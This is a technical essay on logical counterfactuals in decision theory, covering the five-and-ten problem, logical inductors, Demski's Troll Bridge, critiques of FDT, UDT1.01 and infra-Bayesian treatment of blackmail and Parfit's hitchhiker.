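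P(*o* | *a*) = P(*o* and *a*) / P(*a*)

If an agent knows its own code well enough to be certain that it won't do *a*, the probability of any outcome conditional on *a* is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein raise this problem first for evidential decision theory (EDT) and then for updateless decision theory (UDT), which would have to condition on its algorithm returning a policy that it does not return.

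Schwarz notes that many philosophers and mathematicians reject the assumption that a conditional probability is undefined whenever its condition has probability zero. One can treat conditional probabilities as basic and let the agent have them even for acts it is sure not to do. This avoids the division by zero but leaves open what those probabilities should be, which is the question the agent started with.

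Making the agent slightly unsure of itself also removes the zero, but its estimates then depend on irrelevant information about why it might do something unusual. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take the $5, would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and would lose $50 elsewhere if damaged. Given that it takes the $10, it expects a total of 10 − 50 = −40 dollars, so it takes the $5. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar agent, which would pay a significant sum to have itself reset if it learned that it was about to take the best action.

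An agent could reason itself into paying a blackmailer. Suppose it is almost sure that it will pay and thinks it would refuse only because of a malfunction. The blackmailer predicted its behavior by studying the code of a working agent, so a malfunction wouldn't have stopped her from sending the letter. Refusing then seems to cost $1,000,000 and deter nobody, so the agent pays, and its belief that it would refuse only because of a malfunction turns out to be right.

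### Logical induction

The decision rule lacked a full definition partly because nobody had a good theory of uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory requires certainty about every mathematical truth, including those no one has had time to prove. In 2009, Dai left this problem to his "mathematical intuition" subroutine. In 2016, researchers largely filled the gap with an algorithm called a logical inductor.

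The algorithm works like a market. Simple programs trade shares in mathematical statements, and each share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true. The price of a share is the algorithm's current probability for the statement. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits. If it kept giving 50% to a type of statement that is nearly always true, some trader could make unlimited profits by buying those shares, so the algorithm eventually raises their price.

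If a program always produces outputs in a certain range, a logical inductor learns this long before it could check every output. It assigns a probability of about 10% to some remote digit of π being a 7, unless it can find a pattern. It also gives its future beliefs more weight than its present ones, and its beliefs become fully consistent in the limit.

An agent with these beliefs can estimate what its own computation will return, but it still has no way to judge the outputs it doesn't return. If the agent always pays, every bet on what will happen if it refuses is void, so traders who are wrong about the result of refusing never lose money. One remedy is to make the agent act at random on rare occasions, so that it gets some experience of every option.

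Random experiments would mislead the agent about blackmailers. By the time the agent refuses at random, a blackmailer who predicted that it would probably pay has already sent her letter. The agent learns that each refusal costs $1,000,000. It never sees what would happen if its policy were to refuse, because that would require the blackmailer to have made a different prediction.

### Troll Bridge

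The AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes a more general failure in *Troll Bridge*, using results that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the first version means that the agent's axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA), are inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. The agent takes whichever action has the highest payoff it can prove, and wades if it can't prove anything.

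Let *q* be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves *q* and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays more than −10. PA can also confirm that the agent crosses. It therefore proves that the agent gets −10 and that it gets something else, so PA is inconsistent.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So *q* is true if it is provable.
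4. PA can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves *q*.

The agent finds the proof of *q* and wades through the stream. Demski doesn't object to the decision, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, but he does object to the reason for it. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed the bridge, yet it is certain that it would be blown up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

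An agent that weighs probabilities makes an outright mistake. Suppose it maximises expected value, except that a chicken rule makes it cross if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10, it would never cross to maximise expected value. If it crossed, it would be because of the rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem again, the agent proves that crossing leads to −10, so it doesn't cross.

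The size of the penalty makes no difference. If the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001, crossing would be worth the risk as long as the chance of safety was above one in ten million, but the agent would still refuse because it thinks there is no chance of safety.

Logical induction doesn't help. An agent that uses it and occasionally explores at random may cross the bridge for a long time, collecting 10 on nearly every trip, but eventually it finds the proof and stops crossing.

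One reader thought the argument sounded sane when restated. To cross, the agent must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so has proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player considering an unusual move has to work out what would follow on the board. If she instead reasons that she would have to be mad to make the move, and that a mad player would then lose, she will reject it without considering its merits.

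Another reader, Stuart, pointed out that the first proof depends on the agent wading when it can't prove anything. Demski answered that one can change the troll to suit a different agent, and also that whether an agent acts sensibly shouldn't depend on such a detail.

Demski admits that he isn't very worried about trolls of this sort. The example still bears on the 2010 claim, because a trading partner could take the troll's place. Suppose a partner offers the agent a deal worth 10 and would cheat only if the agent had accepted because of the chicken rule. An agent that reasons as it does at the bridge would be certain that its partner would cheat, so it would turn down a beneficial trade.

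Agents that use the chicken rule fail Troll Bridge, but removing the rule would expose them to the vacuous proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski thinks are much more common. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses an earlier, more abstract form of Troll Bridge against a different proposal, that a conclusion follows from a false assumption if its proof from the assumption is much shorter than the shortest refutation of the assumption. This would explain why "if 678 × 987 were 669,168, the calculators would show 669,168" sounds right. But the troll's argument is also short enough to pass this test.

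### A way across, not yet built

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) considers treating logical counterfactuals as matters of opinion, much as many statisticians treat probabilities. The goal would be to find rules that any reasonable set of answers to questions like "what would happen if I crossed?" must obey, rather than the one correct answer. One such rule is that if the agent does cross, the outcome must match its answer. Such an agent can prove that crossing leads to disaster and still expect, counterfactually, that crossing would be fine. The troll's argument then fails, because a proof that crossing is bad no longer guarantees that the agent stays away.

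So much freedom creates another problem, Demski argues, because if an agent's counterfactual expectations ever differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a series of bets on which it is bound to lose money. He therefore wants the two to agree in every real situation and to be able to differ only inside a hypothetical one, such as the supposition in the troll's argument. In his example, an agent simply happens to expect 10 from crossing, both counterfactually and conditionally. One reader objected that this doesn't explain where the expectation comes from, and that a new troll might exploit whatever a concrete theory contained. Demski says that he has not yet constructed such a theory.

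Even a finished version would leave the 2010 claim unproved. Demski states that none of his proposals handles updateless problems such as counterfactual mugging, and refusing a blackmailer who has already made a mistake is such a problem.

### Which function is the machine computing?

In his critique of FDT, MacAskill raises the more basic objection that no fact determines which function a physical process computes. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that differs only in showing a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if the minus sign means the same in both countries, but the same function if the foreigners use it to mark positive numbers instead of negative ones. MacAskill thinks that there are only two physical processes here, and that the rest is interpretation. If so, whether a predictor has run "the same algorithm"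 as the agent is also a matter of interpretation, and FDT gives no definite advice.

A defender can reply that the two functions don't have to be the same. Anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows, whatever the signs mean. A graph can therefore connect both displays to one node and put a change of sign on one of the arrows. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar allowance for an opponent who copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. A blackmail victim needs to know whether the blackmailer's prediction depends on the victim's answer, and relabelling the answers doesn't affect that.

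This is a good answer to the case of the calculators, but a critic can go further. With a complicated enough scheme of interpretation, one can read any calculation into the motion of molecules in a rock. The usual response is that such a scheme does all the calculating itself, so someone who looked at the rock would learn nothing about the answer. So only fairly simple schemes should count. But simplicity is a matter of degree, and FDT doesn't specify how simple a scheme must be. This hardly matters for an exact simulation, but it matters more for a blackmailer who relies on a rough theory of how her victims think.

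Recognising an algorithm is also difficult in practice. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would notice that its opponent runs the same program if the opponent's version was written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Proof-based UDT seems to avoid the problem, because any proof about the consequences of the agent's output must already account for every copy that matters. But the agent needs a program describing the whole world before it can search for proofs, and somebody has to decide how to write that program.

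### Drawing the dependence in

Formal versions of FDT usually start after this step. MacDermott and colleagues give every variable in a causal graph a second node for the rule that produces it. The agent's decision has a node for her decision rule, for instance, and a prediction has a node for the way the predictor makes it. If *D̃* is the node for the agent's decision rule and *U* is her utility, an FDT agent chooses the rule *d̃* that maximises

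*E*(*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*))

This definition is complete once the graph is given. For a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs. In the first, changing the agent's rule changes only what her own machine produced from the source code, so her twin's rule stays the same and the formula gives defection. In the second, which they call "logical-causal", changing her rule changes what the source code produces wherever it is run, so her twin's rule changes too and the formula gives cooperation. The extra arrow in the second graph is a logical counterfactual that someone has already worked out by hand.

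One could estimate the probabilities that the older theories need. For evidential decision theory (EDT), it is enough to observe similar agents making the same decision. For causal decision theory (CDT), one would assign acts to agents at random, in a way that no predictor could foresee, and record the results. There is no equally direct experiment for a logical node, which represents a function's output, because nobody can assign a function an output that it doesn't have.

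The paper's listed contributions are the definitions, a classification of decision theories, and a test of when certain problems are well defined. They do not include a theorem about threats. The victim's choice depends on whether the graph has an arrow from the victim's rule to the blackmailer's prediction. With the arrow, refusal follows by simple arithmetic if the prediction is accurate enough, and without it the victim pays.

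### UDT1.01

Diffractor, who devised the ROSE value, tried in 2024 to turn UDT into something a computer with limited resources might run. *UDT1.01*, a series of ten posts, first states in full what the theory requires. At each of *n* steps, the agent makes an observation and then acts. The environment gives the probability of each next observation. Since other agents may be predicting the agent, those probabilities can depend on its whole policy, including what it would do after observations it never makes. UDT recommends the policy with the highest expected utility.

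This definition is complete, but it requires comparing far too many policies. With two possible observations and two possible actions, ten steps allow 1,023 different histories of observations and about 10³⁰⁸ policies. The description of the environment is just as unmanageable, because it must give the results of every policy.

It also takes the logical counterfactuals as given. As Diffractor observes, an agent that supposedly hasn't updated on anything begins with an enormous amount of information about how the world responds to each policy, and nobody explains where this information came from. The agent couldn't learn it all from experience, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes every other, and no agent can do well in all of these. Diffractor blames this for a decade of slow progress on UDT and proposes considering only environments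 with more structure.

The main restriction is that small changes in what the agent is likely to do should have proportional effects on what happens elsewhere. If refusing 1% more often makes a letter slightly less likely, refusing 2% more often reduces its likelihood by twice as much. The agent can then track how each action in each situation affects each other situation, without considering whole policies. In the ten-step example, that takes roughly two million numbers. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post, cuts this to roughly two thousand by recording only how each action affects the agent's overall prospects. Similarly, someone may know that keeping secrets generally helps them without knowing exactly when.

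The resulting rule adds up several effects of an action:

- its ordinary effects on the future
- its effects on the past, through people who predicted it
- its effects on other ways things might have gone, as in counterfactual mugging
- a correction for cases in which an early commitment has a power of its own, which the later self would overlook

The agent uses its present beliefs to judge the ordinary effects. It judges the effects on the past and on other possibilities using the beliefs of its most recent earlier self who could still have made a commitment and hadn't yet seen the outcome. In blackmail, this is the self just before the letter might have come. That self knew that refusing would make a letter less likely, so its beliefs count in favour of refusing even after the letter has arrived.

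The correction is needed because waiting to decide is generally, but not always, valuable. Suppose an agent must choose between two options, one worth 10 and the other worth nothing, without knowing which is which. It can expect 5 if it chooses now and 10 if it first works out which is better. But waiting can be a mistake against an opponent who can see the commitments an agent makes now but isn't clever enough to predict what it would decide later. A crude blackmailer might be such an opponent, and a victim who planned to refuse but hadn't yet said so would fail to deter him.

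In this theory, earlier commitments matter but aren't absolute. In the post's example, someone who made a promise with one life at stake may break it when it turns out that the whole world is at stake. This conflicts with the 2010 claim, though it seems sensible. An agent that had resolved to refuse blackmail might give in if the threat was much worse than it had imagined, which gives blackmailers a reason to make threats nobody has thought of.

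Diffractor writes that the attempt to define the rule "didn't quite succeed", although its outlines are visible. One obstacle is that logical inductors are hard to use in it. The agent has to hold beliefs about a huge number of possible histories and consult only the few that matter. According to a later post in *UDT1.01*, the traders in a logical inductor may look at the price of any statement before betting on another, so finding the probability of one statement requires working out the prices of all the rest. The opening post gives only the usual calculation in favour of refusing in XOR blackmail, not a general theorem about threats.

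### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision developed by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, reaches some of UDT's conclusions without logical counterfactuals. The agent considers a set of possible environments, each of which responds only to what the agent actually does. It judges a policy by how well that policy would do in the worst environment in the set. Which environment is worst can depend on the whole policy, so to the agent it is as if the world had predicted its policy.

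The theory represents a predictor as several environments, one for each possible prediction. Under a convention called the Nirvana trick, an environment becomes infinitely good if the agent proves its prediction wrong, so it can then never be the worst case. In effect, the agent ignores the possibility that the predictor has made a mistake she could expose.

We can try the method on the blackmailer who writes only to people who will pay her $1,000 and on the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, assuming neither ever makes a mistake.

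| | If predicted to pay | If predicted to refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blackmail: pays** | letter comes, loses $1,000 | no letter, loses nothing | loses $1,000 |
| **Blackmail: refuses** | letter comes, prediction proved wrong | no letter, loses nothing | loses nothing |
| **Hitchhiker: pays** | reaches town, loses $1,000 | dies in the desert | dies |
| **Hitchhiker: refuses** | reaches town, prediction proved wrong | dies in the desert | dies |

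The agent refuses the blackmailer, as an FDT agent would, but has no reason to pay the driver. If the driver wrongly predicts that the agent will refuse to pay, the agent dies in the desert and never reaches town to prove her wrong. The theory therefore covers problems in which a false prediction might come to light, including Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail. It excludes problems in which a prediction can prevent the situation it is about, such as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. If the driver sometimes gave lifts to people she expected to refuse, a paying agent would have a chance of proving her wrong, and would be right to pay.

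The theory can also take account of evidence without abandoning earlier plans. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, an agent who observes something keeps two extra numbers for each environment: the probability of getting into her present situation, and the expected utility from the cases in which she doesn't get into it. In counterfactual mugging, suppose she has just learned that the coin landed heads, which had a probability of ½. If the predictor expected her to hand over the $100, the other half of the cases contributes ½ × $10,000 = $5,000, so paying is worth $5,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. If the predictor expected her to refuse, paying would prove him wrong, so the worst case for paying is $4,950. The worst case for refusing is $0, so she pays.

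A theorem about this rule shows that the agent never wants to depart from her earlier plan. If she would have resolved to refuse blackmail before any letter came, she still refuses when one arrives, without having to bind herself. The theorem doesn't imply that she will plan to refuse. If her set includes an environment in which a blackmailer writes to everyone and always carries out the threat, her worst-case loss is $1,000,000 if she refuses and $1,000 if she pays, so she plans to pay. An FDT agent would first ask how common such blackmailers are. The infra-Bayesian agent gives no weights to the environments in her set, so she pays even if she finds this one far-fetched.
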